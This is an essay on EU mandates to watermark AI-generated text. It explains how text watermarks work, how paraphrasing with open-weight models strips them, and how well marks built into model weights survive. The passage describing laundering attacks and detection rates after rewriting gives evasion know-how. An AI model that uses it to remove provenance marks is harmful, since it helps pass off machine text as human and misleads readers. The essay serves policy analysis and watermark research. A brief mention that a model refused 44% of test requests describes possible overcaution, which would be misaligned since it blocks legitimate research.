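# Can mandates to mark AI-generated text work when any open-weight model can remove the mark?

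## The marking mandate and the argument that one unmarked model defeats it

In the debate about AI, provenance is information about where a text came from, mainly whether an AI model wrote it and whose model it was. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer generative AI to make their output machine-recognisable as AI-generated. Such a legal duty is called a marking mandate. For plain text, the best-known providers have turned to text watermarks, which are statistical patterns in a model's word choices that readers do not notice. Software called a detector uses a secret key to score a text for one provider's watermark and reports whether the watermark is likely present.

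Suppose that someone asks Claude, Anthropic's model, for a 600-word article on heat pumps, and the article contains a watermark. A detector should have little trouble finding it at that length. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) describes tests on psychology texts in which OpenAI detected its own watermark in about 95% of passages half as long. The same person then has a second, smaller model, downloaded months ago and running on a laptop, restate the article paragraph by paragraph. The new version keeps the facts, the order of the points and the conclusion, but its wording comes from the second model, which adds no watermark. When an editor with access to Anthropic's detector submits the new version, the detector finds no watermark.

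The model on the laptop is open-weight, meaning its developer published the trained parameters, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware. Laundering means passing marked text through another model to remove the mark while keeping the meaning. It takes a few minutes and no technical skill beyond installing a program, so many people have concluded that a marking mandate for text cannot work.

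### Why the mark has to sit in the words

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) illustrates the method with a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The model could equally well write "overcast" or "grey" next, and a random number normally decides between them. With the watermark on, a secret key and the preceding few words decide instead. The same thing happens at many points in a long answer, wherever two or more tokens (words or pieces of words) would do equally well. No single choice reveals the watermark, but someone with the key can check whether the choices together follow the key more closely than they would by chance.

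Images, audio and documents can also carry signed metadata, a note attached to the file that records which tool made or processed it. A cryptographic signature makes any change to the note detectable. The common standard is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that maintains it. Even on files, the note is easily lost. OpenAI acknowledges in describing its own image marking that uploads, format changes and screenshots can all remove it.

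Plain text has no place to store such a note. When a person copies a chatbot's answer into an email, only the characters are copied. The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, observes that a chat answer is no "artifact to pass around", so there is nothing for a provider to sign. The mark therefore has to be in the choice of words, which a rewrite changes.

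### Who marks text in December 2026

The duty to mark now also covers older generative systems. Those on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Another firm, Paul, Weiss, gives 2 February 2027 as the deadline for making watermark detection work across providers.

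A voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can comply with the law. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. The European Commission's (2026) list, updated on 18 November, has 266 signatories, 103 of which signed the part for providers. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic are among them. The American company xAI is not, and neither are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three Chinese developers of open-weight models. The European Commission describes the Code as optional but the legal duty as binding, so companies that have not signed must still comply.

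A signature is also a poor guide to how a company marks its text. Anthropic has gone furthest. Its help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, lists text watermarks for nineteen models, from Opus 3 to the current Fable 5.2. Anthropic warns there that on six of the older models the mark may fail when a user changes the sampling settings. The company marks text worldwide because, it says, it has no durable way yet to limit the watermark to one region.

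Google had already put its SynthID-Text watermark into Gemini in 2024, and Anthropic uses a version of the same method. It is less clear whether Google also marks the text that other companies' products get from Gemini through its programming interface (API). In a forum post headed *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking*, the developer of a small EU-based game reported finding the watermark documented only for the Gemini app and website, with no definite statement about API text.

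OpenAI, which held back longest of the three, announced its watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), it still described text watermarking as early and significantly limited. OpenAI planned to roll out the watermark to eligible EU users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex over the following weeks. API customers anywhere in the world can turn it on, but it is off by default. A month after the announcement, in *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand*, Hamamoto (2026) could not confirm that the watermark had reached individual users.

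It is less clear whether the remaining companies mark their text. Meta and Mistral have promised to follow the Code, but this does not prove that they mark their text today, and both have released open-weight models. It is also unclear whether the Chinese developers mark the text they serve to Europeans. Hamamoto looked for a statement from xAI about its Grok model and found none, but he does not treat this as proof that Grok's text is unmarked.

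So only some AI-generated text is marked, even before anyone removes the marks. For a user in Chicago, ChatGPT produces unmarked text by default, while Claude produces marked text.

### The argument for defeat

The case against the mandate is usually made in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it has six premises:

1. Rewriting by an unmarked model removes the mark.
2. Capable unmarked models are freely available, and nobody can add a mark to the copies already downloaded or call them back.
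3. The law does not reach these models or the private people who run them.
4. One gap of this kind ruins the benefit for everyone, because a reader whose detector finds nothing cannot tell human writing from laundered writing.
5. The people the mandate is meant for, those who pass off machine text as human, will use the gap.
6. No coalition of companies or states can close the gap, and neither can any enforcement point, meaning a party on the path from model to reader on whom the law can place a duty, such as a site that hosts models or a platform that publishes text.

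If all six are true, the mandate burdens the companies that obey it and gives readers nothing they can rely on.

Goedecke gave the clearest version of this argument a month before the duty took effect. He holds that even a relatively weak unmarked model can strip a watermark, because the watermark is in the choice of words and any thorough rewording disturbs it. Rewording an article takes far less ability than researching and composing one, so a person can have the strongest marked model write the article and a much smaller unmarked one reword it. Open-weight models do not have to match the best commercial models for this to work.

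The providers concede most of this. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes its watermark, and Rijo reports that in OpenAI's tests, detection fell to 17% once a quarter of the words had changed. Anthropic adds that a text with every word rewritten is arguably no longer AI-generated. That is reasonable when a person rewrites the text by hand, and Goedecke agrees, but it does not apply to laundering, where a machine chose the words both times.

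There is little open disagreement about the availability of unmarked models. Hamamoto, citing the researchers behind SynthID-Text, writes that nobody has a practical way to force a watermark onto a model that someone else has downloaded. Goedecke goes further. He allows that every provider might one day have a legal duty to watermark, but replies that tiny models on a home computer are good enough to paraphrase. On that view, the scope of the duty hardly matters, because no company controls how people use a model stored on their own computers.

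The argument depends on the fourth premise more than the premise's usual treatment suggests. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* makes a version of the point about images, that one company's marks can keep that company from adding to the problem but do nothing about pictures from tools that do not mark. This is an objection to partial coverage, which may still be worth having. To show that one unmarked model defeats the mandate, the argument needs the stronger claim that a single gap destroys the value of all the remaining marks.

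Whether one unmarked model defeats the mandate depends on whether a reader wants to use a detector's positive or negative results. A positive result keeps most of its value however many people use such a model to remove marks. It indicates that a marked model probably handled the text, subject to the detector's false-positive rate, the share of unmarked texts that it wrongly reports as marked. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, points out that a positive result would not establish who wrote a text or how much a person edited it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warns press offices that a release drafted by a person and only translated or tidied by Claude could carry the mark.

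Anthropic itself tells users that the absence of a mark does not show that a person wrote the text, and it gives half a dozen innocent reasons, apart from laundering, why a mark might be missing. A university would therefore be wrong to clear a student because a detector found no mark. The fourth premise looks right for anyone who wants to certify human authorship, but much less secure for a platform that only wants to catch the large volume of undisguised machine text.

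How much AI-generated text people disguise will depend on how many of them take the trouble. Goedecke expects a "plethora of tools" that will let people with no technical skill strip watermarks, and InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) describes a cat-and-mouse contest between the providers and open-source developers that began as soon as the providers switched their marks on. The existence of tools is some evidence that people want them, but we can infer little from it about what share of users will use them.

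Critics tend to assert the last premise, that nothing can close the gap, more than they argue for it. Goedecke's title includes the word "always", but most of his essay is about what watermarks can do by themselves. The Code's drafters did not rely on watermarks alone. Their second draft, as quoted by the sceptical Substack writer mvidmar, acknowledges that no single marking technique suffices and calls for metadata, watermarks and central logging or fingerprinting together. Plain text carries no metadata, which leaves the watermark and whatever records the providers keep.

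Goedecke's prediction of a free public detector has also failed so far. A launderer could have consulted one after every change until the result came back negative. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted their detectors to approved organisations such as researchers, regulators and newsrooms. Launderers without access cannot check whether their changes have worked, though a thorough rewrite does not need such feedback to succeed. The restriction also prevents ordinary readers, whom the law is meant to benefit, from checking text.

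### The reply that evasion need only cost something

Defenders of the mandate mostly grant that laundering works, but they argue that a mandate can still be effective by making evasion harder. Hamamoto calls the watermark a speed bump. Text copied straight from a chatbot now carries a trace that platforms can filter on at scale, and many people who would paste that text will not install a second model to remove the trace.

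The legal standard supports this reply more than it supports the argument that one unmarked model defeats the mandate. The AI Act requires marking that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible, and Hamamoto reasonably concludes that a mark need not resist a determined attacker to meet that standard. In a May 2026 study of text marking, the European Commission (2026) defined robustness as the maturity of a technique and "its resilience to editing". Resilience is a matter of degree, so a watermark that survives light editing but fails under a full rewrite has some of it. The Code is more demanding because it calls for a mark that is difficult to separate from the content, and Goedecke has a fair point that text watermarks don't fit that description well.

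The reply addresses only premises 4 and 5. It holds only if marks on undisguised text are worth having even though disguised text gets through, and if the effort of disguising text deters enough people. Neither condition follows from the design of the watermark. A mandate could work against hurried students and careless content farms but do nothing about a well-funded propaganda office, and a legislator who had the propaganda office in mind would be right to call that a failure.

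The effort needed to remove the mark can also change. In the heat-pump example, most of the effort went into finding and installing the second model, and restating each further article takes only a paste and a short wait. If someone put that model behind a web page with a single button, nobody else would have to install it. The case for the mandate as a deterrent would then depend on the obstacles to running such a page, which are partly legal and partly a matter of who is willing to host it.

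## How a text watermark works and what rewriting does to it

Premise 1 is that rewriting by an unmarked model removes the mark. More precisely, rewriting weakens the mark by lowering the score a detector computes for the text. The detector reports a watermark when that score passes a threshold. How far the score falls depends on how strongly the provider marked the text and how much of the original wording survives. Whether the remaining mark is still detectable depends on the length of the text.

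### Two ways to steer the choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. In Anthropic's weather example, "overcast" and "grey" might each have a probability of 30%, with the rest spread over "windy", "damp" and thousands of less likely words. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one. A provider can watermark the text at this step by changing the probabilities or by changing only the source of randomness for the draw.

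The scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) changes the probabilities from which the model draws each token. Providers have since moved to other methods, but researchers still use this one as a benchmark. Before each draw, the software applies a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns any input into a random-looking number, to the preceding token. That number determines a random split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. In the simplest version, the model may write only green tokens. Anyone who knows the hash function can later rebuild every split and count the green tokens. Because human writers don't know the lists, about half the tokens in their text will be green, compared with all of them in the marked model's text.

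The strict rule makes the text worse because it can ban the obvious next word. "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but the model cannot write it if it is on the red list. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore added a softer rule that multiplies the weight of every green token by a constant. With a constant of about 7.4, one of the settings they analysed, the model chooses a green token over an equally likely red one 88% of the time. It still chooses a red token that had a probability of 99.9% before the change more than 99% of the time. The mark therefore comes almost entirely from places where the model has several plausible tokens to choose from.

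SynthID-Text, the method in Gemini and, in an adapted version, in Claude, changes the source of randomness. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe it as a knockout tournament between candidate words:

1. The software hashes the secret key together with the last four tokens, which gives a seed for this position in the text.
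2. From the seed it computes a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary. It repeats this with a different function for each round of the tournament.
3. It draws a field of candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities. A tournament of three rounds needs eight candidates, and a likely word can appear among them several times.
4. The candidates meet in random pairs. In each pair, the word with the higher score for that round advances, and a coin toss settles ties. The last word left goes into the text.

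Suppose the field holds "overcast" four times, "grey" three times and "windy" once, and that in the first round only "grey" has a score of 1. Then "grey" wins every first-round match against another word. After a different run of four tokens, "overcast" might have the higher score instead. Across all possible seeds, either word in a pair is equally likely to have the higher score, so the winner of a match has the same probabilities as a single ordinary draw.

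This holds only for matches between two candidates. If three compete and two are the same word, that word should win two times in three, but under the tournament rules it wins only seven times in twelve. Dathathri and colleagues call the two-candidate version non-distortionary. Their distortionary version uses larger matches, which leave a stronger mark but lower the text's quality somewhat.

The detector recomputes the scores for each token in a text and averages them. The average is about one half for unmarked text and somewhat higher for marked text. The detector needs the key but not the model, so checking a text takes little compute.

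The tournament also doesn't seem to make the text worse for readers. Google served marked and unmarked answers to Gemini users, and the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% across about 20 million responses.

Outsiders cannot see how strongly providers apply the method. Anthropic has not disclosed how many preceding tokens its version uses or when it leaves a token unmarked. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to find Claude's watermark without the key by checking whether the model's choice among four words shifted with the digits just before it. The published test found no watermark in ten set-ups, although Anthropic says the model carries one.

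One possible explanation is that SynthID-Text skips the mark when the same run of preceding tokens has already occurred. If the software also counts runs in the user's prompt, a test that supplies the digits in the prompt will measure unmarked words. Desyatirikov showed this on an open model but could not establish that Claude works this way. A redesigned test found a large shift in Claude Fable 5.1 and little shift in two models that Anthropic then listed as unmarked. The result was still inconclusive under the rules he had set beforehand, because Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than for others. Independent evidence on how well these marks survive rewriting therefore comes almost entirely from open implementations, whose settings may differ from the providers'.

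### Why predictable text carries little signal

A tournament between eight copies of the same word has only one possible winner, whatever the key. The signal at each position therefore depends on how much choice the model had. For the first round of the tournament, the winner's average score works out as

0.5 + 0.25 × (1 − Σp²)

where the p's are the probabilities of the possible words, and 1 − Σp² is the chance that two draws produce different words. If two words are equally likely, the average is 0.625. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, the average is 0.505, barely above what unmarked text would give. With a single round and a strict threshold, a detector would need about 256 tokens of the even choices to recognise the mark, and about 163,000 tokens of the lopsided ones. Further rounds add evidence, but each uses up some of the available choice, so the gain shrinks from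 round to round.

Computer code leaves little room for a watermark because, at most points, one continuation is much more likely than the others. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a short loop that adds up a list of numbers, which a person and a model would write almost identically after the first few characters. Facts also limit the choice of words. As Anthropic points out, only one word can follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so the watermark can't affect the choice. Proofreading leaves little room too, because the model chooses only the few words it corrects.

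Dathathri and colleagues observe that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that training on human preferences, which turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot, can narrow the choice further. As models improve, the mark may therefore get weaker in ordinary prose too, even if nobody tries to remove it.

### What the detector counts

The green list gives the simplest version of the statistics, and SynthID-Text's average score behaves in much the same way. Let T be the length of the text in tokens, G the number of favoured tokens in it, and γ the share of favoured tokens that unmarked text would contain by chance. The detector computes

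z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1−γ)T)

The numerator is the surplus of favoured tokens over the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance surplus or shortfall. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4, which unmarked text exceeds about three times in 100,000.

With γ = 0.5, a text of 400 tokens (roughly 300 words) would contain about 200 favoured tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of 10. If 65% of the tokens are favoured, G is 260 and z is 6, far beyond what chance could explain. If a rewrite lowers the favoured share to 53%, G is 212 and z is 1.2. About one unmarked text in nine scores at least that high, so flagging texts at that score would mean falsely accusing many writers.

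The rewritten text still has a surplus of favoured tokens, which could be detected in a longer text. If the share of favoured tokens stays constant, z grows with the square root of the length. At a 65% share, z reaches the threshold of 4 on average after about 178 tokens, and at 53% after about 4,444. About half of texts of those lengths would still fall short. A rewritten 600-word article has less than a fifth of the 4,444 tokens needed at 53%.

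These lengths are much shorter with a milder threshold. Many experiments use a false-positive rate of 1%, which corresponds to a z threshold of about 2.3. The average text reaches that threshold at about 60 tokens before rewriting and about 1,500 after. A claim that rewriting removes a watermark is therefore hard to interpret without a text length and a false-positive rate.

A rewrite does not have to change most of the words to reduce the surplus this much. When the seed depends on the four preceding tokens, a token keeps its mark only if it and all four of its predecessors stay as they were. If an editor changes a share c of the tokens at random places, only (1−c)⁵ of the positions keep their mark. For a 400-token text that starts at 65%, this gives:

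| Tokens changed | Positions that keep their mark | Favoured share | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 65% | 6.0 |
| 5% | 77% | 62% | 4.6 |
| 10% | 59% | 59% | 3.5 |
| 25% | 24% | 54% | 1.4 |

Real edits tend to come in clusters, which leaves more of the marked runs intact. Still, the table is consistent with what the providers report. Anthropic expects its mark to survive light editing, and OpenAI seldom detected its mark once a quarter of the words had changed, although OpenAI's method may not look back exactly four tokens.

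A scheme that looks back over only one token withstands editing much better. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered an editor who changes 200 tokens of a 1,000-token text written under the strict green-list rule. The z-score would still be about 6.3 if the editor knew the lists and made the most damaging change every time, and about 19 if the editor did not know them. They concluded that removing the mark from a long text requires changing roughly a quarter of the tokens or more. A language model that restates an article paragraph by paragraph easily changes that many.

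### Detection before anyone rewrites the text

The effect of laundering also depends on how many marked texts a detector finds when nobody launders them. OpenAI's detector found nearly all of them in the company's own tests. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports much lower detection rates for the public version of SynthID-Text.

They ran its non-distortionary setting on two open-weight chat models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions with and without the watermark, and wrote ten solutions to each of 364 programming problems. For every text length, they set the detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the unmarked answers. At 200 tokens, a length the EU's Code of Practice uses as a cutoff, the detector found the mark in 39% of each model's marked prose answers. At 400 tokens, it found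 the mark in 59% of Gemma's and 56% of Llama's.

For code, detection was barely better than chance. A randomly chosen marked program had a higher detection score than a randomly chosen unmarked one 55% of the time for Gemma and 57% for Llama, where guessing gives 50%. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, and most were short. Marked programs passed their tests as often as unmarked ones on Gemma and about three percentage points less often on Llama. These results give little support to the fear that watermarks would ruin code, which dominated the public reaction to Anthropic's announcement.

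With this set-up, the detector would miss four in ten marked prose answers of about 300 words, even if nobody had altered them. Claude's and Gemini's detectors may do better. Nemecek and colleagues used the plain average of the scores, whereas the public release also includes a trained detector, and the providers may have chosen stronger settings.

Detection also depends on the model. In *SAMARK*, Huo, Qu and colleagues (2026) detected SynthID-Text in at least 99% of unedited texts from two base models at the same false-positive rate. Base models have not been trained as chatbots and choose their words more freely. Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected their own mark in 98.4% of 200-token texts at the much stricter threshold of z = 4, but they used a small, early model and a scheme that changes the word probabilities.

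A false-positive rate of 1% is too high for many uses. A university that checks 10,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 100 of them. With a threshold of z = 4, it would probably flag none or one, but it would miss more of the watermarked essays.

### Detection after a rewrite

Some of the best measurements of how well watermarks survive paraphrasing come from researchers trying to build more robust ones. Huo and colleagues had a commercial model, GPT-4.1-mini, rewrite marked web text and book summaries from two base models. After a thorough rewrite, the detector still found SynthID-Text in 10% to 25% of the texts and the green-list mark in 27% to 46%, depending on the model and the kind of text. Before the rewrite, both marks were detectable in nearly every text.

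*Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (Aremu, Poppi and Lukas, 2026) reports that its own system did poorly after paraphrase, so it does not raise the concern that researchers who propose a new mark have some interest in making older ones look weak. The researchers had an AI agent tune the green-list scheme for different kinds of request and told it to put robustness first for requests that invite misuse. Across all requests, the tuned marks were detectable in 97.5% of untouched texts at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On the misuse-prone requests, detection after paraphrase was 17% with a general-purpose rewriter and 14% with one trained specifically against this scheme, against a target of 50%. Two standard settings of the same scheme did worse, at 1% to 9%. Marks built into a model's weights do somewhat better, but *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) reports that paraphrasing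 reduced their detection from 92–95% to 35–57%.

Aremu and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten texts kept their meaning, so some of the successful removals may have produced useless text. This is unlikely to be true of most of them, because modern models paraphrase competently. Using an automated measure of meaning, te Lintelo and colleagues found that their paraphrases were much closer to the original than a second answer to the same prompt was.

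Of the two older schemes, the green list survives rewriting better than SynthID-Text in Huo and colleagues' tests, but it also ranks near the bottom for writing quality. The more strongly a scheme influences word choice, the more evidence it leaves and the more it harms the text. Google, whose customers could go elsewhere if its answers got worse, chose the version that preserves quality, and Anthropic says its own version has no practical effect on quality either. Such a mark is more acceptable to users but easier to remove by rewriting, which is a problem for the mandate.

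Premise 1 is still not quite true as stated, because some marks remain detectable after a rewrite. Suppose a detector recognises 10% of watermarked texts that have been rewritten, wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts, and gives independent results for different texts. Ten rewritten articles then have a 65% chance of producing at least one positive result, compared with about 10% for ten articles written unaided. This could help a publisher or platform that sees many texts from one account, but it is little help to a teacher with one essay. Detection rates would probably be lower for chat models, where the mark starts out weaker.

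### Whether every watermark must fail

These tests concern particular schemes, but *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that under two assumptions no scheme can produce a strong watermark. A strong watermark is one that an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase without seriously damaging the quality of the text. The theorem does not rule out weak watermarks, which only have to survive a specified set of changes and at a minimum must remain detectable when someone copies and pastes the text unchanged.

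The two assumptions concern what the attacker can do:

- **Judging quality.** The attacker can tell whether a changed text still answers the original request as well as before. The authors argue that checking a text is no harder than writing one, so a model good enough to write the text can also judge it.
- **Making small changes.** The attacker can alter a text at random so that the result has a reasonable chance of being as good as before. Many such changes in a row must also be able to lead from any good answer to practically any other.

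Under these assumptions, the attacker can make a random change to the text, keep it if the quality holds, discard it otherwise, and repeat. This produces a random walk through the set of good answers. After enough steps, the walk's position no longer depends on the original text, which mathematicians call mixing.

The proof then uses the detector's false-positive rate, ε. A detector that rarely flags unmarked text must classify nearly all good answers as unmarked, whoever wrote them. Marked texts therefore make up only a small part of all good answers, and after enough random changes, a text will almost certainly be outside that part. The attack succeeds with a probability close to 1 − ε. The attacker does not need the key or even need to know which scheme the provider uses.

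The attacker also does not need a model as good as the marked one. Zhang and colleagues made the changes with a small open model that only fills in short gaps. In principle even random words would work, since the attacker discards the bad ones, but this would take far longer. In their experiments on news texts from Llama-2-7B, the average z for the green-list mark fell from 6.2 to 1.6. GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred the original only slightly, with an average verdict of −0.09 on a scale from −1 (strong preference for the original) to +1 (strong preference for the altered text).

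A model used to remove watermarks therefore need not be a good writer, which supports Goedecke's claim that tiny models are enough. But the theorem does not show that watermarks are useless. First, it sets no useful upper limit on the work needed to remove one. The number of steps depends on how fast the random walk mixes, which nobody can calculate for real language, and a slow enough walk would be impractical. Second, it does not guarantee that the text keeps its meaning. The altered text only has to be as good an answer as the original, so an essay may turn into a different essay that would get the same grade. That is enough for a student with a homework question, but not for someone who needs to keep a particular set of facts and arguments. Third, it does not rule out weak watermarks, which Zhang and colleagues say can still make it more expensive or inconvenient to cheat or spread misinformation.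 The mandate's defenders claim something close to this for it.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm*. They made up to 1,000 successive changes to marked texts, then asked a language model which of two starting texts each result came from. With stronger models handling the hard cases, the models identified the right text every time, so the texts had not mixed. Measured against human raters, the best automated judge of quality was right about 77% of the time. The full attack, run on three schemes, removed the mark in 26% of cases. That figure fell to about 10% after people checked whether the texts had kept their quality.

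This is good evidence that the theorem does not describe practice, but much weaker evidence against premise 1. The heat-pump article from the laptop would also be easy to match with its original, because it has the same facts in the same order. But a watermark detector works from only the key and the new words, without the original, and those words can look entirely unmarked while the content is still recognisable.

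The researchers also set a stricter standard for success than an attacker needs to meet. Raters had to find the new text at least as good as the old one, but someone who wants to pass off an article as human writing can accept a slightly worse one. Finally, the researchers assumed, as the theorem does, that the attacker's model is much weaker than the marked one. If it is not, the attacker has no reason to start from marked text. The models that did the rewriting in these experiments were far behind those anyone can download in December 2026.

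### Marks in the meaning instead of the words

A rewrite can change the words but keep the meaning, so an obvious remedy is to put the mark in the meaning. Software represents each sentence's meaning as a point in a mathematical space, and the key selects favoured regions of that space. The model drafts many versions of its next sentence and keeps one whose meaning falls in a favoured region. The detector checks whether more sentences fall in those regions than chance would explain. Swapping in synonyms hardly moves a sentence's point, so the mark should survive.

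Earlier schemes of this kind had a weakness. The favoured region for each sentence depended on the sentence before it or on its place in the text, so a rewrite that merged sentences or changed their order scrambled the pattern. Huo and colleagues designed SAMARK to avoid this by making the test for each sentence depend on that sentence alone. They compared it with SynthID-Text, the green list and two of the earlier meaning-level schemes, SemStamp and PMark. The ranges below cover two models and two kinds of text, at a false-positive rate of 1%:

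| Scheme | Detected, untouched | Detected after a light rewrite | Detected after a thorough rewrite | Tokens generated per token kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 99–100% | 24–44% | 10–25% | 1 |
| Green list | 100% | 56–78% | 27–46% | 1 |
| SemStamp | 95–97% | 29–50% | 17–40% | 65 |
| PMark | 96–98% | 24–52% | 28–58% | 50 |
| SAMARK | 94–99% | 78–93% | 73–90% | 47 |

SAMARK's result is an exception to premise 1. If it held up in use, most articles would still be recognisable after an ordinary paraphrase, and the technical half of the argument for defeat would look much weaker. The result does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the theorem allows the attacker to change the meaning and the rewrites in the test kept it.

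The main obstacle to using SAMARK is the number of tokens it generates, shown in the last column. It discards most of the sentences it drafts, so it generates about 47 tokens for each token of finished text. Generating tokens is a large part of the cost of running a model, and providers are unlikely to accept anything near that increase when SynthID-Text adds almost nothing to the cost and may satisfy the law. Huo and colleagues suggest that models that compose whole sentences at once could one day make the discarded drafts unnecessary.

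The effect on quality also varies. In one of the four settings, an AI judge preferred the marked text in 82% of comparisons and the unmarked text in 5%, but in another it preferred the unmarked text by 46% to 34%. Unlike non-distortionary SynthID-Text, the scheme doesn't guarantee that the model's answers keep their original probabilities. It is also likely to work less well on short texts, since a 200-token answer might have only ten sentences to count.

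A less demanding compromise is to add a meaning-level signal to SynthID-Text's word-level one. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* (2025) presents one such hybrid, SynGuard. Across four kinds of alteration, SynGuard raised the average F1 score, a measure that combines missed marks and false alarms, by 11.1% over SynthID-Text alone. This gain is useful but much smaller than the drop in detection that laundering causes.

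Aremu and colleagues point out that a watermark that survives harmless edits can also survive edits that change what the text says. Someone could take a marked answer from Claude, alter a few words so that it gives dangerous medical advice, and present the watermark as proof that Claude wrote it. A provider that makes its watermark harder to remove therefore has to consider how much easier this makes it for others to frame the provider.

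Even a watermark that survived every rewrite would appear only in text originally written by a marked model. The laptop's owner can skip Claude and have the downloaded model write the heat pump article from the start. The article may be less accurate or less polished, but it won't have a watermark unless one is built into the downloaded model.

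## Whether openly released models can be marked or recalled

Premise 2 is that capable unmarked models are freely available and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded or add a mark to them. If the laptop model in the heat-pump example had its own watermark, the rewrite would replace Anthropic's mark with another developer's, and an editor with the right detector could still recognise the article as machine-written. The premise therefore depends partly on whether developers can mark a model before they publish it, and whether the mark survives users' later changes to the model.

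### Why the mark has to be in the weights

The green list and SynthID-Text both depend on software that is separate from the model. Anthropic runs that software on its own servers, but someone who runs an open model on their own laptop also runs the software, and can delete the lines that use the key. They may not need to, because, as *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out, the programs people use to run open models may not support watermarking at all.

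The mark in an open-weight model therefore has to be in its weights, the trained numbers from which it computes the probabilities. If the developer adjusts the weights so that the probabilities slightly favour certain tokens, an ordinary random draw produces marked text. Changing the sampling settings doesn't remove this mark. Gu and colleagues found that the mark became easier to detect when the software picked the most likely tokens more often.

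### Ways to mark the weights

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that changes only the last step of the calculation, where the model gives every token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The method adds a small random number to each token's score, which makes some tokens slightly more likely throughout the text and others slightly less likely. The detector uses these numbers as its key. It adds up the numbers for each distinct token in a text, and a high total indicates the mark. When the added numbers were large enough, the detector found at least 80% of marked responses of about 300 tokens from a small model, OPT-1.3B.

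The method needs a component called an output bias, which most open models lack. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists Llama, Qwen and Mistral among those without one. A developer would have to add it, and a user could find and delete it without harming the model.

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) hides random noise in a model by adding it to one block of existing weights in a single layer. To check a text, the detector computes how each of those weights would have to change to make the text more probable. If the changes match the noise more closely than chance would explain, the text probably came from the marked model.

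Gu and colleagues train the model instead of editing it. One copy, the teacher, writes with an ordinary watermark, and a second copy, the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. This worked well with Llama 2 7B when the green list depended on one preceding token: an unmarked text would have about a 7 in a billion chance of scoring as high as the student's typical text. When the green list depended on two preceding tokens, that chance was about 10%, and training for five times as long reduced it only to 1.2%. Another scheme, which used four preceding tokens, left almost no trace in the student's text. This is discouraging for SynthID-Text, which also uses four preceding tokens, although Gu and colleagues did not test it.

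A newer method, *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026), is also designed to make the mark survive paraphrase. It alters the model's final layer so that the meaning of the text so far selects one of a fixed set of green lists, or a blend of several. A paraphrase tends to select the same lists, so more of the mark remains. The detector compares how probable the text is under the marked model and under the unmarked original. It found nearly all marked texts of 200 tokens at a false-positive rate of 1%. After another model had paraphrased them, it still found 91% of those from Llama-2-7B and 79% of those from Mistral-7B, compared with 55% and 41% for GaussMark.

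Many recent open-weight models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts. For every token, a router scores the experts and activates only the few that score highest (*PathMark*, 2026). *PathMark* puts a mark in this routing, but te Lintelo and colleagues classify it as a mark that appears only on special trigger inputs. The owner can use it to prove that a model is stolen, but it does not help identify ordinary text that the model wrote. Another scheme, WaterMoE, adjusts the router while the model is running, so a user who controls the software can leave the adjustment out.

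Te Lintelo and colleagues' own method uses a secret key to select three experts in the later layers and trains them to favour a green list of tokens. The detector runs a suspect text through the marked model to find where those experts would have been active, and counts green tokens only there. Across eight models, it detected an average of 92.5% of 300-token texts at a 1% false-positive rate, but only about half of 100-token texts. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the three experts are hidden among 1,020 candidates. On two other models, disabling every candidate removed the mark but lowered benchmark accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points.

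### How long the marks last

People who download open models often compress them to fit smaller computers, merge two of them by averaging their weights, or fine-tune them by training them further on new text. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier marks against all these changes on Llama-2-7B. The table gives the share of 200-token texts in which the detector found the mark. The false-positive rate was 5%, so even if a change removed the mark completely, the detector would still flag about 5% of texts.

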